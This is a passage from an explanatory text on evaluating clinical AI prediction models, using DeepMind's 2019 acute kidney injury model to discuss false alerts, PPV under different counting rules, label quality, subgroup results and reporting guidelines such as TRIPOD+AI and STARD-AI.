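Tomašev and colleagues reported the ratio of false to true alerts and also examined what happened to the patients. They found that 49% of the false alerts fell in admissions that did include an episode of AKI, so these alerts flagged the right patient at the wrong time.

Some of these alerts were early, raised more than 48 hours before the injury. Dinerstein puts them at a quarter of all false positives. Others were trailing alerts, raised after an episode had already begun or ended. The paper also reports that 15.2% of false alerts were less than a day too early and 2.9% were less than a day too late. "Too early" must mean that the episode began within a day after the 48-hour window closed, because an alert 20 hours before an episode would have counted as correct.

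The other 51% fell in admissions without any recorded AKI. Many of those patients had known risk factors, such as existing kidney disease.

Joseph Vassalotti, a kidney specialist and chief medical officer of the National Kidney Foundation, called the study "promising" in Scientific American but wanted the developers to refine the algorithm to give fewer false positives. King replied that the false positives were not a "real, tangible concern" because about half were early or trailing and most of the rest occurred in people who already had a kidney problem.

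A worked example shows how much King's reply helps. Among 300 alerts, of which 100 are true and 200 false, about 98 of the false alerts fall in admissions with AKI. If a quarter of all the false alerts are early, there are 50 early alerts and about 48 trailing ones, and roughly 30 of the early ones missed the window by less than a day.

| Rule for counting | Correct alerts | Alerts counted | PPV |
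|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 100 | 300 | 33% |
| Also accept alerts less than a day too early | 130 | 300 | 43% |
| Also accept all early alerts | 150 | 300 | 50% |
| Accept all early alerts and ignore trailing ones | 150 | 252 | 60% |

The choice of rule nearly doubles the PPV without any change to the model.

### Whether an early alert is partly correct

There is a good argument for giving some credit to alerts that come more than 48 hours before an injury. A doctor alerted 55 hours before would do the same things as one alerted 45 hours before, and the patient would benefit about as much. The 48-hour limit has no special biological meaning, and it would be odd to treat the earlier alert as no better than one for a patient whose kidneys stay healthy.

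But King's reply omits that crediting early alerts makes it easier for any alert to be correct, because AKI has longer to follow. If an alert counted as correct whenever AKI developed later in the same stay, a program that flagged patients at random on admission would have a PPV of about 13%, based on Dinerstein's incidence, and a lower PPV under the 48-hour rule. Some of the apparent improvement from the published 33% to the 50% in the table therefore comes from the looser rule, which raises the baseline. A fair report would use the same rule for sensitivity, which would need recalculating because an episode with only an early alert would now count as predicted.

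An early alert may also do less good than its timing suggests. If a nurse finds normal creatinine on the day of the alert and the next day, and concludes that the model was wrong, they may pay less attention when the injury is closer.

Trailing alerts come after the injury has begun, when the creatinine has usually risen and the doctors may well know about the injury, so they give no early warning. They may be less misleading than alerts about healthy patients, but they still interrupt someone. A hospital could remove many of them by silencing the model for a while after each diagnosis, but this might also hide a second injury.

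King's point about existing kidney disease is the weakest of the three. Dinerstein reads the same finding more generously, noting that these patients have the most pressing need for preventive care. That may be true, but their doctors already know they have kidney disease. To test whether the alerts add anything, we would need to compare how often AKI follows an alert in patients with kidney disease with how often it occurs in such patients generally. The share of false alerts that concern them doesn't show this. If nearly all of the true alerts concerned them too, the model might be doing little more than identifying people with kidney disease.

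On balance, early alerts should count as partly correct and be reported on a separate line with the length of the delay, while the PPV of 33% stays as the main result. Tomašev and colleagues did roughly this. According to Socha and Singh, Tomašev and colleagues described their false-positive count as conservative, which is fair for the early alerts. Vassalotti's complaint still partly holds, because even if we count every early alert as correct and exclude every trailing one, 102 of the remaining 252 alerts concern patients who did not develop AKI during their stay.

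### Missed episodes and unreliable labels

The discussion in 2019 focused on the model's false alerts, but the model also missed 44.2% of AKI episodes. Van Biesen and colleagues suggest that a large proportion of AKI may be as unpredictable as a coin toss. They may be right, but that wouldn't make 55.8% the most that any model could detect. A researcher who had tried only the boosted trees, which detected 36% of episodes, could have given the same explanation for the episodes they missed.

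The labels are also open to doubt. Van Biesen and colleagues point out that most AKI algorithms claim to follow the KDIGO criteria but use only the creatinine part and ignore urine output. Such labels miss patients whose creatinine stays steady but who pass so little urine that they have AKI under KDIGO. They add that urine output may be the cheapest continuous predictor, and that teaching staff to monitor it might do more good than building prediction models.

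Tomašev and colleagues also labelled patients as "no AKI" when their records lacked the tests needed to decide. Van Biesen and colleagues object that this merges people who had healthy kidneys with people whom nobody checked. If an unchecked patient really has AKI, an alert from the model counts as false, and a failure to alert does not count as a miss. Suppose the model predicts 56 of 100 recorded episodes and 5 of another 20 that doctors overlooked. Its measured sensitivity is 56%, but its true sensitivity is 61 out of 120, or 51%.

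The overlooked patients would gain most from an automatic warning, but a model trained on these labels will tend to miss them too.

Van Biesen and colleagues also raise the problem that test orders can reveal a doctor's suspicion. The network can pick this up because it has an input for whether each measurement is present. The editorial then considers how people would behave once the system was running. Doctors who trusted the alerts might wait for one before ordering tests, but the model would need those tests before it raised an alert. If the hospital avoided this by testing everyone, an order would no longer signal suspicion as it had in the training data, and the model's estimates might be badly calibrated.

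It is hard to say how serious this is for the DeepMind model, because the published 55.8% combines the periods before and after a doctor first ordered a kidney test.

### Calibration, confidence and example patients

The paper includes calibration plots, which matter because the PPV is an average over all the alerts. A PPV of 33% could come from a model that gives every flagged patient a risk near 33%, or from one that flags some patients at 80% and many more at 15%. A doctor would want to treat a patient at 80% differently from one at 15%, but can do so only if the risk estimates are trustworthy.

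Tomašev and colleagues also assessed the model's confidence in each prediction, which is separate from the predicted risk. One common way to measure confidence is to train many copies of a network from different random starting points and compare their risk estimates for the same patient. If the estimates all fall between 35% and 45%, the prediction is fairly stable, but if they range from 10% to 80%, a doctor should put little weight on the average. This method catches only some mistakes, because copies trained on the same records share the same faulty labels and gaps. Their estimates can therefore be close together and all wrong.

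The team chose the paper's example patients systematically and included the model's failures as well as its successes. This matters because a team with hundreds of thousands of records could find a striking success for almost any model, and a reader who saw only that case could not tell how typical it was.

### One health system, mostly men

Women made up 6.38% of the patients, and the team acknowledged that the model performed worse for them. A DeepMind spokeswoman told Rowe that the model predicted 44.8% of AKI in women and 56% in men (*Google’s AI firm targets kidney disease, draws critics*). The overall sensitivity of 55.8% is therefore very nearly the result for men. If women had half of the episodes at another hospital, and the model worked as well for each sex as it did at the VA, the overall sensitivity there would be about 50%.

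The model may have done worse for women for some reason other than having too few to learn from, since 6.38% of 703,782 patients is about 45,000 women, more than the total number of patients in many medical studies. A University of Michigan team that reconstructed the model later suggested that the cause might be how VA hospitals treat women, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*. The model did better for African American patients, predicting 60.4% of their AKI, compared with 54.1% for all other groups combined.

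Vassalotti also noted that the VA's records hold more information than typical ones and that it tracks patients well between facilities, and doubted that the model would work as well where a doctor has no records from before the admission. The model relies on two years of history and may perform much worse without it. All the data were also retrospective. The team tested the model on stays that were already over, so nobody had to cope with laboratory results that arrived late or records that staff corrected afterwards.

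Other researchers could not easily check these results because DeepMind kept its code private and access to the VA records was restricted. Kiraly found the results very credible but said that nobody could reproduce them independently, and that the paper gave too little detail about where the network differed from a standard design. The careful reporting is good evidence that the team measured what it said it measured, but it cannot replace a test of the same program by a second team on other patients.

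### No evidence yet that the alerts help

The study did not test whether patients do better when their doctors receive the alerts. Kiraly called for a clinical trial, ideally randomised, to find out. Van Biesen and colleagues doubt that even accurate alerts would change much, because the right response to a high risk of AKI is a set of preventive measures that every patient should get anyway. Their argument is too sweeping, because hospitals do not have the staff to monitor everyone closely, and some patients need a drug despite its risk to the kidneys. In both cases it helps to know which patients are in most danger.

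Results from earlier alerts give some reason for caution. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 review, cites a randomised trial at several hospitals in which alerts based on creatinine had no overall benefit and may have done harm at some sites. Those alerts came after the creatinine had changed, so the trial did not directly test a model that warns earlier.

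On the day the *Nature* paper appeared, researchers published an evaluation of Streams, a DeepMind phone app that sent AKI alerts to staff at the Royal Free Hospital in London. Streams used a fixed formula from the National Health Service and no AI. Suleyman and King (2019), in *Using AI to give doctors a 48-hour head start on life-threatening illness*, report that specialists using the app reviewed urgent cases within 15 minutes, a process that might previously have taken hours, and that the share of AKI cases missed fell from 12.4% to 3.3%. Dinerstein reports that the same evaluation found no measurable improvement in patients' recovery from AKI.

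DeepMind told Rowe that it hoped to validate the model with the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), first on past records and then on current patients, before studying whether its predictions changed care. The VA said in 2019 that its Palo Alto hospitals would explore clinical use of the model. When the Michigan team published its findings, the model was still not in widespread use, and the VA told reporters that it was continuing to study different approaches.

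## Choosing a reporting guideline and meeting its requirements

The DeepMind team tested its model for acute kidney injury (AKI) only on old records. The next steps would have been a pilot on hospital wards and then a randomised trial, and each would have needed its own reporting guideline. Readers need different facts about each kind of study because different things can go wrong. A study of old records can suffer from leaked information or faulty labels, while staff in a pilot may misread or ignore the alerts.

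### Which guideline fits which study

| Guideline | Kind of study | Example for AKI |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Building or evaluating a prediction model | Testing on old records whether a model predicts AKI within 48 hours |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Measuring the accuracy of an AI-based diagnostic test | Comparing a program that detects existing AKI on ultrasound with specialists' diagnoses |
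| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Trying out a decision support system on a small scale in real care | Sending alerts to one ward for three months |
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Planning a clinical trial of an AI intervention | The protocol for a randomised trial of the alerts |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reporting the finished trial | The results of that trial |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Using a large language model, a program that generates text | Estimating AKI risk from doctors' notes |

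Collins and colleagues list all of these except TRIPOD-LLM, which came out later. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which experts developed alongside SPIRIT-AI. A team follows SPIRIT-AI when writing the trial protocol and CONSORT-AI when reporting the trial, so a reader can compare the two documents. A trial report has to cover the 25 items in the general CONSORT 2010 checklist and the 14 that CONSORT-AI adds.

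Choosing between TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI can be hard because a model that estimates whether a patient has a disease now is both a prediction model and a diagnostic test. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a 2026 guide for dental imaging, recommends STARD-AI for programs that detect a root fracture or a cyst on a scan, and TRIPOD+AI for models that predict how a lesion will behave. The form of the result is a reasonable guide in other fields too. STARD-AI suits a study that compares positive and negative findings with a reference standard (the best available way to establish who has the condition), while TRIPOD+AI suits one whose model combines several predictors into a probability. If a study does both, the team can follow the guideline that matches its main claim and add useful items from the other.

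*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds or changes 18 items in the STARD 2015 checklist, after consultation with more than 240 people. Fourteen of these items are new and four are revised, which brings the total to 40, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows the guideline. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, a 2026 review, warns that the length of the STARD-AI checklist may put researchers off and that the checklist will need regular updates.

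Language models need separate treatment because Collins and colleagues did not consider them when they developed TRIPOD+AI, although they think many of its principles still apply. A team that uses a language model can now choose from at least two guidelines. Klontzas, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2026) present REFINE, a checklist for medical studies of large language models and of foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

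Medical specialties are also producing their own checklists. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* (Oettl, Zsidai and colleagues, March 2026) is a checklist for orthopaedics that emphasises error analysis. It is meant to complement the general guidelines, so an orthopaedic prediction study should still follow TRIPOD+AI. New checklists appear often, so a team should search the EQUATOR Network's online library of reporting guidelines before it starts writing.

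### Judging a study is a separate job

Reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge a study, although the 2026 review of checklists mistakenly lists it as a reporting guideline. It covers quality, risk of bias and applicability. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) defines applicability as how relevant the study is to the assessor's own question or intended use of the model.

PROBAST+AI has 16 questions about model development and 18 about model evaluation. Both sets cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Moons and colleagues note that bias can make a model look worse as well as better. Risk of bias concerns the estimates of performance, not the performance itself, so a poor model can have a low risk of bias. If a team tests a model properly and finds an AUROC of 0.62, the estimate is probably sound and the model is weak. If another team reports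 0.99 because a billing code revealed the outcome, the risk of bias is high and the model's actual performance is unknown.

### How experts agreed on TRIPOD+AI

Collins and colleagues put their 65 candidate items through two rounds of an online survey, with 170 respondents in the first and 200 in the second. Items that at least 70% of respondents rated desirable or essential went through to the second round, and the steering group excluded, merged or reworded the others. An item on involving patients and the public reached only 69% in the second round, but the group kept it for discussion. In July 2022, 28 people attended some or all of a final meeting, where they debated and voted on 17 of the remaining items.

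A process like this tends to produce a list that most experts can accept, and it is likely to exclude demanding items on which they disagree. Collins and colleagues call the result a set of minimum recommendations. The 27 items are divided into 52 subitems. Some apply only to papers that develop a model, some only to papers that evaluate one, and most to both. TRIPOD+AI replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, which authors should no longer use.

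Authors may put details in a supplement or refer to a public protocol. If they cannot answer an item because the information is unknown or irrelevant, they should say so. Collins and colleagues also want authors to submit a completed checklist showing where each answer appears in the paper.

### The outcome and the measures

Item 8a requires authors to define the outcome and the time horizon, and to explain why they chose that outcome and how and when they assessed it. They must also say whether they assessed it the same way across sociodemographic groups. A supplement to the guideline, *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), adds that authors should report how often they checked for the outcome. This matters for AKI because a hospital that measures creatinine every day will record more cases than one that measures it twice a week.

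The expanded checklist also notes that authors may need to confirm that no predictor helped to define the outcome. AKI models can run into this problem because creatinine is usually both a predictor and the basis of the label. A model can legitimately use Monday's creatinine to predict a rise by Wednesday. But suppose a team calculates each patient's baseline as the lowest creatinine of the whole stay and gives the model that baseline on Monday. The baseline may come from a test on Friday, so the model would have information from the future. A reader can spot this only if the paper says how the team calculated the baseline.

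Item 12e requires authors to name every performance measure and plot they used and explain why they chose them. Under the expanded checklist, they should generally report at least discrimination and calibration, including a calibration plot. If the analysis depends on the time until an event, authors must also explain how they handled patients they could not follow for the full period. For example, if a patient goes home 20 hours after a prediction, nobody knows whether AKI developed by hour 48.

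Sensitivity and PPV are not part of this minimum. A paper could report an AUROC and a calibration plot, leave out how many false alerts the nurses would get, and still comply. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, go further and recommend four things as essential:

- the AUROC;
- a calibration plot;
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit;
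- a plot of the estimated probabilities for patients with and without the outcome.

Net benefit accounts for false alerts but does not show how many there are. In the imaginary hospital of 1,000 patients, the model found 60 cases and raised 90 false alerts, for a net benefit of 0.05 at a 10% threshold. A model that found 80 cases and raised 270 false alerts would have the same net benefit, because (80 − 270/9) / 1,000 is also 0.05. Staff would have to handle 150 alerts with the first model and 350 with the second. A study of a model that raises alerts should therefore report sensitivity and PPV as well, even though TRIPOD+AI does not require them.

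### Rare events and alert thresholds

Most patients in a prediction study do not have the event. Machine-learning researchers call this class imbalance, and some correct for it by changing the training data. They may discard many of the patients without the event (undersampling), copy patients with the event (oversampling), or create artificial patients who resemble those with the event (as in SMOTE). Under item 13, authors who do any of this must explain why and how, and describe any later recalibration of the model.

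Recalibration matters because these methods make the estimated probabilities too high. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in the training data have AKI, and the team keeps all 100 but only 100 of the other 900. The odds of AKI in the training data rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so a model that fits the new data well will overestimate every patient's odds of AKI by a factor of nine.

| True risk | True odds | Odds after undersampling | Estimated risk |
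|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 9 to 49 | 16% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

A doctor who wants an alert at a risk of 20% would get one for every patient with a true risk above about 2.7%. The patients remain in the same order, so the problem doesn't show up in the AUROC. In this simple case, the team could correct the probabilities by dividing the odds by nine. In practice, it would usually refit the probabilities on data with the original share of events. Undersampling also discards 800 patients here, and under the expanded checklist, authors should consider this loss when they justify their sample size.

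Item 15 requires authors to say whether the model outputs a probability or a category such as "high risk". If it outputs categories, they must explain how and why they chose the thresholds. The expanded checklist accepts thresholds from earlier studies, clinical guidelines or statistical calculations, and even ad hoc ones, provided the authors say which they used. In the spirit of this item, the Chicago team in the trial of early kidney consultations acknowledged that it set its cutoff at 0.01 partly to make enrolment easier. A hospital that read this would know not to adopt the same cutoff automatically.

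This item formally applies only to papers that develop a model. But according to item 12g of the expanded checklist, a team that tests somebody else's model and chooses its own threshold should also explain that choice.

STARD-AI has a stricter rule about thresholds, item 15c, which requires authors to distinguish cutoffs they set in advance from those they explored afterwards. This matters because a team that tries 50 thresholds on the test patients and publishes the best one will probably overstate how well the model would do on new patients. The same distinction would be useful in prediction studies, although TRIPOD+AI item 15 does not state it explicitly.

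### The number of events and the choice of patients

Items 20a and 21 require authors to report how many participants did and did not have the outcome, and how many participants and events went into each analysis. Under the expanded checklist, authors should also report the number of people if any person contributed several records. Ten thousand predictions from 200 patients provide much less evidence about how the model performs on new people than the same number from 5,000 patients.

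Readers can also use these counts to spot a misleading PPV. The model in the imaginary hospital had a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 90% and a PPV of 40%. Suppose the team had tested it on all 100 patients with AKI but only 100 of the 900 without it. The model would have raised about 60 true alerts and 10 false ones, for a reported PPV of 86%. A reader who saw that half the test patients had AKI would know that this figure could not apply to an ordinary ward.

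The STARD-AI items are more direct on both points. Their wording appears in a copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* that one research team filled in for its own study. Item 28 requires authors to say whether the condition is distributed in their data as expected among the intended patients. Item 30 requires a table of test results against the reference standard, which gives readers the true and false positives and negatives directly. TRIPOD+AI has no equivalent requirement. Readers can reconstruct the table from the number of patients with and without the event, the sensitivity and the PPV, but only if the paper gives all of them for the same unit, such as one prediction per patient.

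Item 16 of TRIPOD+AI requires authors to say whether the patients used to test the model came from a different kind of hospital or clinic than those used to build it, and whether the rules for including patients, the predictors or the outcome changed. Some differences are deliberate, as when a team tests whether a model built in a teaching hospital works in a small rural one. Others can change the results without anyone intending it. If a team built a model to predict AKI of any stage and then tested it only against stages 2 and 3, the PPV would fall sharply, and a reader who missed the change of definition might attribute the drop to the new hospital. STARD-AI item 29 similarly requires authors to assess how an external dataset differs from the data they used to build and test the model.

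### Access to the model

Item 22 requires enough detail about the full model for others to make predictions for new patients and test the model themselves. For a regression model, this may be a printed equation. For a neural network, authors can provide code, a software file or an online service. Item 18f separately covers the code for the study's analysis, which a team might publish in full while keeping the trained model private.

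Authors may also keep the model private. The expanded checklist only requires them to say so clearly and to report any conditions for getting access. This requirement is weak but probably realistic, since a stricter one might lead companies to ignore the guideline. Readers should still give less weight to error rates that nobody outside the team can check.

### Uncertainty, subgroups and limitations

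Item 23a requires performance estimates with confidence intervals, for the whole group and for any key subgroups. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated studies, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. If a model finds 60 of 100 cases, its sensitivity is 60%, with an interval of roughly 50% to 69%. If 20 of those cases were in women and the model found 10 of them, its sensitivity for women is 50%, but the interval runs from about 30% to 70%. These results would not show whether the model works worse for women or equally well. Without the intervals, a reader could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

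Item 23b requires authors to report differences between hospitals or other clusters only "if examined". A team with data from 50 hospitals can pool all the data, publish one sensitivity of 60%, and comply. That average could come from 50 hospitals with similar sensitivities or from 25 with a sensitivity of 80% and 25 with 40%. Item 12d does require the team to describe whether it took such differences into account, so a careful reader can find out if it did not.

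Item 26 requires authors to discuss the study's limitations and their effects on bias, uncertainty and how well the results apply elsewhere. Stating only that the data were retrospective or that some results were missing isn't enough. If some patients had no creatinine tests, for example, the authors should explain that the published sensitivity could be too high. STARD-AI item 33 requires much the same.

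Many people read only the abstract, and TRIPOD+AI has a separate 13-item checklist for it. Authors must name the measures they used to assess performance (abstract item 8) and report the estimates with confidence intervals (item 11). Neither item specifies which estimates belong in the abstract, so a team can put its AUROC there and leave a PPV of 10% for the results section. A fair abstract for a model that raises alerts would give the sensitivity and the PPV at the same threshold.

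### What the guidelines require about errors

Sensitivity does not show which patients a model missed or why. Neither TRIPOD+AI nor its expanded checklist has a separate item on analysing individual errors. The closest item covers results by subgroup. These results can show that a model does badly for women or older people, but only if the team thought to compare those groups. If the model tends to miss patients whose blood results reach the record late, a breakdown by age and sex may not show it.

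| Guideline and item | What authors must report about errors |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | No item on individual errors |
| STARD-AI, item 23 | Details of any error analysis, if they did one |
| CONSORT-AI, item 19 | The results of any error analysis and how they identified the errors, or a reason for not doing one |
| DECIDE-AI, item 13a | Any significant errors, with their frequency, apparent causes, effects on care and whether anyone could correct them |

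CONSORT-AI item 19 requires a team that did no error analysis to explain why, whereas the STARD-AI item allows the team to say nothing. In the completed STARD-AI checklist that gives the wording of the items, the team left the space beside item 23 blank. A reader cannot tell whether the team did no error analysis or did one and forgot to note the page. A sentence in the paper such as "we did not analyse individual errors because the records lacked clinical notes" would have made this clear.

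Liu and colleagues define a performance error as any instance in which the AI fails to perform as expected. This could be a wrong prediction, a failure to produce any output, or a small drop in accuracy, and the investigators have to specify which they mean. The guideline's developers worried that AI can make mistakes that are hard to foresee or notice, and that a hospital system could repeat the same mistake across thousands of patients.

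This argument applies just as well before a trial. Many prediction models never reach one, so if researchers wait until then to study the errors, nobody may ever do it. It is also better to discover that a model misses a certain kind of patient on old records than on a ward. Error analysis takes a lot of doctors' time, but item 19 would allow a team testing ten rough models to give that as its reason for not reviewing the mistakes of all ten. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may find CONSORT-AI useful at earlier stages, and item 19 is the part most worth borrowing for a prediction study.

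### Why there is no minimum sensitivity or PPV

None of these guidelines sets a minimum performance, with good reason. The PPV depends on how common the condition is. A test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% has a PPV of 82% where one patient in five has the condition, and 15% where one in a hundred has it. If journals required a PPV of at least 50%, the same test would pass in the first setting and fail in the second. The acceptable PPV also depends on what follows an alert. A PPV of 15% may be acceptable if the alert leads to a cheap blood test, and 82% may be too low if it leads to major surgery. A useless program could meet a minimum sensitivity even more easily, because flagging every patient finds every case.

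A fixed minimum would also tempt researchers to change how they count correct alerts. The PPV of the 2019 AKI model rises from 33% to 50% if all early alerts count as correct, so a team that needed 50% to get published would have a strong motive to count them that way. Teams with weak models might not publish at all, and other researchers would then waste years on the same idea.

But disclosure works only if somebody reads the details and knows how to judge them. A busy hospital manager may take a statement that a paper "followed TRIPOD+AI" as a mark of quality. Collins and colleagues describe a literature in which many models compete to predict the same outcome and authors often exaggerate their results. A journal that demands a completed checklist does little to reduce the number of useless models. The conditional items weaken disclosure further, because a team that never compares its hospitals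 or looks at its errors has fewer unfavorable results to report.

The case against a universal minimum still seems stronger, because no single number could suit both a blood test and an operation. But a team can set its own minimum. Before looking at the test results, the team could write in its protocol that the hospital would use the model only if the model found at least half of all AKI episodes with no more than three false alerts for each true one, and explain why it chose those limits. Item 18c of TRIPOD+AI requires authors to say where readers can find the protocol or state that they did not prepare one. The team could still choose a very low minimum, but readers could see it and check whether the model met it.

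### Checking the 2019 AKI paper against six items

The 2019 *Nature* paper was published when TRIPOD 2015 was the current guideline. It could not have followed TRIPOD+AI, which came out five years later. Comparing the paper with TRIPOD+AI shows what a similar paper would need to report today.

| TRIPOD+AI item | What the 2019 paper reported | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 8a: outcome and horizon | AKI within 48 hours of each six-hourly prediction | Largely met, although the labels are open to doubt |
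| 12e: measures | AUROC, AUPRC, sensitivity, ratio of false to true alerts, and calibration plots | Largely met; the plots put predictions into 20 groups, where the expanded checklist suggests a smooth curve |
| 15: output and threshold | A risk estimate, with alerts at a PPV of 33% | Output clear; the choice of threshold is debatable, since missed cases may matter more than false alerts |
| 22: access to the model | The team could not release its code, which used proprietary libraries, but described its methods in detail | Partly met; the restriction is clear, but outsiders could not run the trained model |
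| 23a: performance in subgroups | Separate results for patient subgroups in the supplement | Met for subgroups |
| Abstract item 11: estimates with confidence intervals | 55.8% of episodes, 90.2% of those leading to dialysis, and two false alerts for each true one | Partly met; no confidence intervals |

The paper does well for its time. It reported performance in key subgroups, which the guideline at the time did not require and TRIPOD+AI later recommended. The missing intervals in the abstract probably matter little for the overall sensitivity, because the interval would be narrow in a study of more than 700,000 patients. The abstract also leaves out the number of AKI episodes, which abstract item 9 now requires.

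Lack of access to the model is more serious, because a network that another team built from the published description would make different errors from the original.

None of the TRIPOD+AI assessments in the table would be different if the team had left out some of the paper's most useful information, including the analysis of false alerts and the five successes and five failures selected as examples.

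## Stating what counts as a correct prediction

TRIPOD+AI requires authors to define the outcome and the prediction horizon. If a model scores each patient once, these two definitions nearly determine which predictions were correct. If it scores patients several times a day, the study needs more rules, because the model may raise five alerts about one patient, or raise one after the injury has begun. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, call such choices the framing of the problem, and point out that documenting the framing makes results from different studies easier to compare.

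### One hospital stay, scored five ways

An imaginary patient stays in hospital for six days. A model estimates the patient's risk of acute kidney injury (AKI) on admission and every 12 hours after that, which makes 12 predictions. The AKI begins at hour 100, and the prediction horizon is 48 hours.

| Time of predictions | Predictions | Alerts | Result with a 48-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 0 to 48 | 5 | 2 (hours 24 and 36) | Both alerts are too early, so they are false |
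| Hours 60 to 96 | 4 | 2 (hours 72 and 84) | Both alerts are correct; the other two predictions are false negatives |
| Hours 108 to 132 | 3 | 2 (hours 108 and 120) | Both alerts come after the AKI began, so they are false |

Four predictions fell in the 48 hours before the AKI and the model flagged two of them, so its sensitivity per prediction is 50%. Two of its six alerts were correct, for a PPV of 33%. If the whole admission counts as one unit, sensitivity and PPV are both 100%, because the patient developed AKI and had a correct alert beforehand. Other reasonable rules give values between these, or lower.

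| Counting rule | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Every prediction counts | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Every prediction counts, but scoring stops when AKI begins | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| As above, and a correct alert must give at least 24 hours' notice | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Consecutive alerts count as one, and scoring stops when AKI begins | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
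| The admission counts once | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

The best rule depends on what the hospital's software will do. If the software stops alerting when AKI begins, it makes sense to stop scoring then too. If it continues to alert nurses after the diagnosis, the PPV should include those alerts. A minimum lead time should reflect how long the planned response takes. Twenty-four hours is strict for AKI, but with no minimum, an alert ten minutes before onset counts as a success.

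Counting by admission can make a model look worse as well as better. Suppose one patient with AKI has four correct alerts, and four patients without AKI have one false alert each. The PPV is 50% per prediction but 20% per admission, because four of the five flagged patients didn't have AKI.

Specificity tends to be lower when researchers count by admission rather than by prediction. If 2% of a model's predictions for healthy patients are false alerts, its specificity per prediction is 98%. A healthy patient who received 20 predictions during a stay would have a 33% chance of at least one false alert if the errors were independent, so specificity per admission would be 67%. Real errors cluster in the same patients, which makes the drop smaller, but longer stays still create more chances for a false alert.

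A study that reports results per admission should also state when an alert must occur to count as correct. If the imaginary patient had only the alerts at hours 24 and 36, the model would score 100% under a rule that accepts any alert before the AKI, but zero under a rule that requires an alert in the 48 hours before it.

### Several alerts for one event

Researchers disagree about whether two well-timed alarms for the same event count as two correct predictions or one. *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) uses definitions from earlier work on intensive care. Event recall is the share of events that had an alarm, and alarm precision is the share of alarms that came within the prediction horizon of an event. Under these definitions, several alarms can be correct for the same event.

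*A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) uses one-to-one matching, so an event can make only one alert or group of alerts correct. For the imaginary patient, with scoring stopped at onset, this would lower the PPV per alert from 50% to 25%. The paper merges repeated alerts into "prediction episodes" for anticipating treatments but counts individual alerts for detecting deterioration. Its two precision figures therefore have different units, which readers can tell only because the paper explains the matching. It also allows a deterioration alert to match an event that began up to two hours earlier. This is fair if the aim is to notice that a patient is getting worse, but an alert after onset gives no advance warning.

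Merging alerts can make a model seem to send fewer alerts than it does. A nurse who gets six alerts about one patient is interrupted six times, even if the researchers later count them as one. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* therefore also reports the number of raw alerts per detected event, which would be six in this example. Any study that merges alerts should report this number, which is easy to add.

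### Horizon and lead time

A longer horizon raises the PPV. In a study of *sepsis prediction for the general ward setting* (2022), 20.9% of patients who crossed the alert threshold had a sepsis-related event within 24 hours, while the PPV for a sepsis-related treatment or outcome within 48 hours was 29.1%. (The two descriptions of the event differ slightly, so the extra day may not account for the whole increase.)

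Lead time is the time from an alert to the event. Authors have to say which alert they start from. The imaginary patient's first alert came 76 hours before the AKI, but the first correct one came 28 hours before. A team that reported the PPV with a 48-hour horizon and a lead time of 76 hours would be counting the same alert as a false positive in the PPV and as an early warning in the lead time.

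This seems to happen in practice. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* reviews 13 AKI models, one of which has a 48-hour horizon but median lead times of 54 to 90 hours at outside hospitals. Those medians are possible only if the lead time includes alerts raised before the 48-hour window opened. The model's PPV was 24.1%. Lead time means little without the PPV at the same threshold, because a model that flagged every patient on admission would have the longest lead times.

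The start of scoring also limits the lead time. In *Continuous and early prediction of future moderate and severe Acute Kidney Injury*, the median lead time in the internal test was 6 hours for patients whose AKI began 12 to 24 hours after they entered intensive care, and 15.5 hours for those whose AKI began later. The paper attributes the difference to the model improving as more data arrive. That may be part of the reason, but a patient whose AKI begins 20 hours after admission also can't get more than 20 hours' notice. In another study, *Prospective and external evaluation of an AI model*, the first prediction came on average 9 hours after admission to intensive care, because the model needed both a creatinine result and a urine measurement. With that delay, a patient whose AKI began at hour 15 could get at most 6 hours' notice. If the AKI began at hour 5, there would be no prediction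 to score, and the authors would have to decide whether to count the case as missed or exclude the patient.

The review's authors did not pool the results of the 13 models, partly because the horizons and units of analysis differed too much.

### Epic's AKI model at Mass General Brigham

The records company Epic sells a model that estimates inpatients' risk of hospital-acquired AKI every hour. In a 2024 *NEJM AI* study, Sayon Dutta and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, tested it on 39,891 hospital stays and scored it both ways. HealthITAnalytics' *Epic Risk Model Moderately Successful at Predicting Acute Kidney Injury* gives these results for stage 1 AKI, along with the AUROCs from Epic's own tests.

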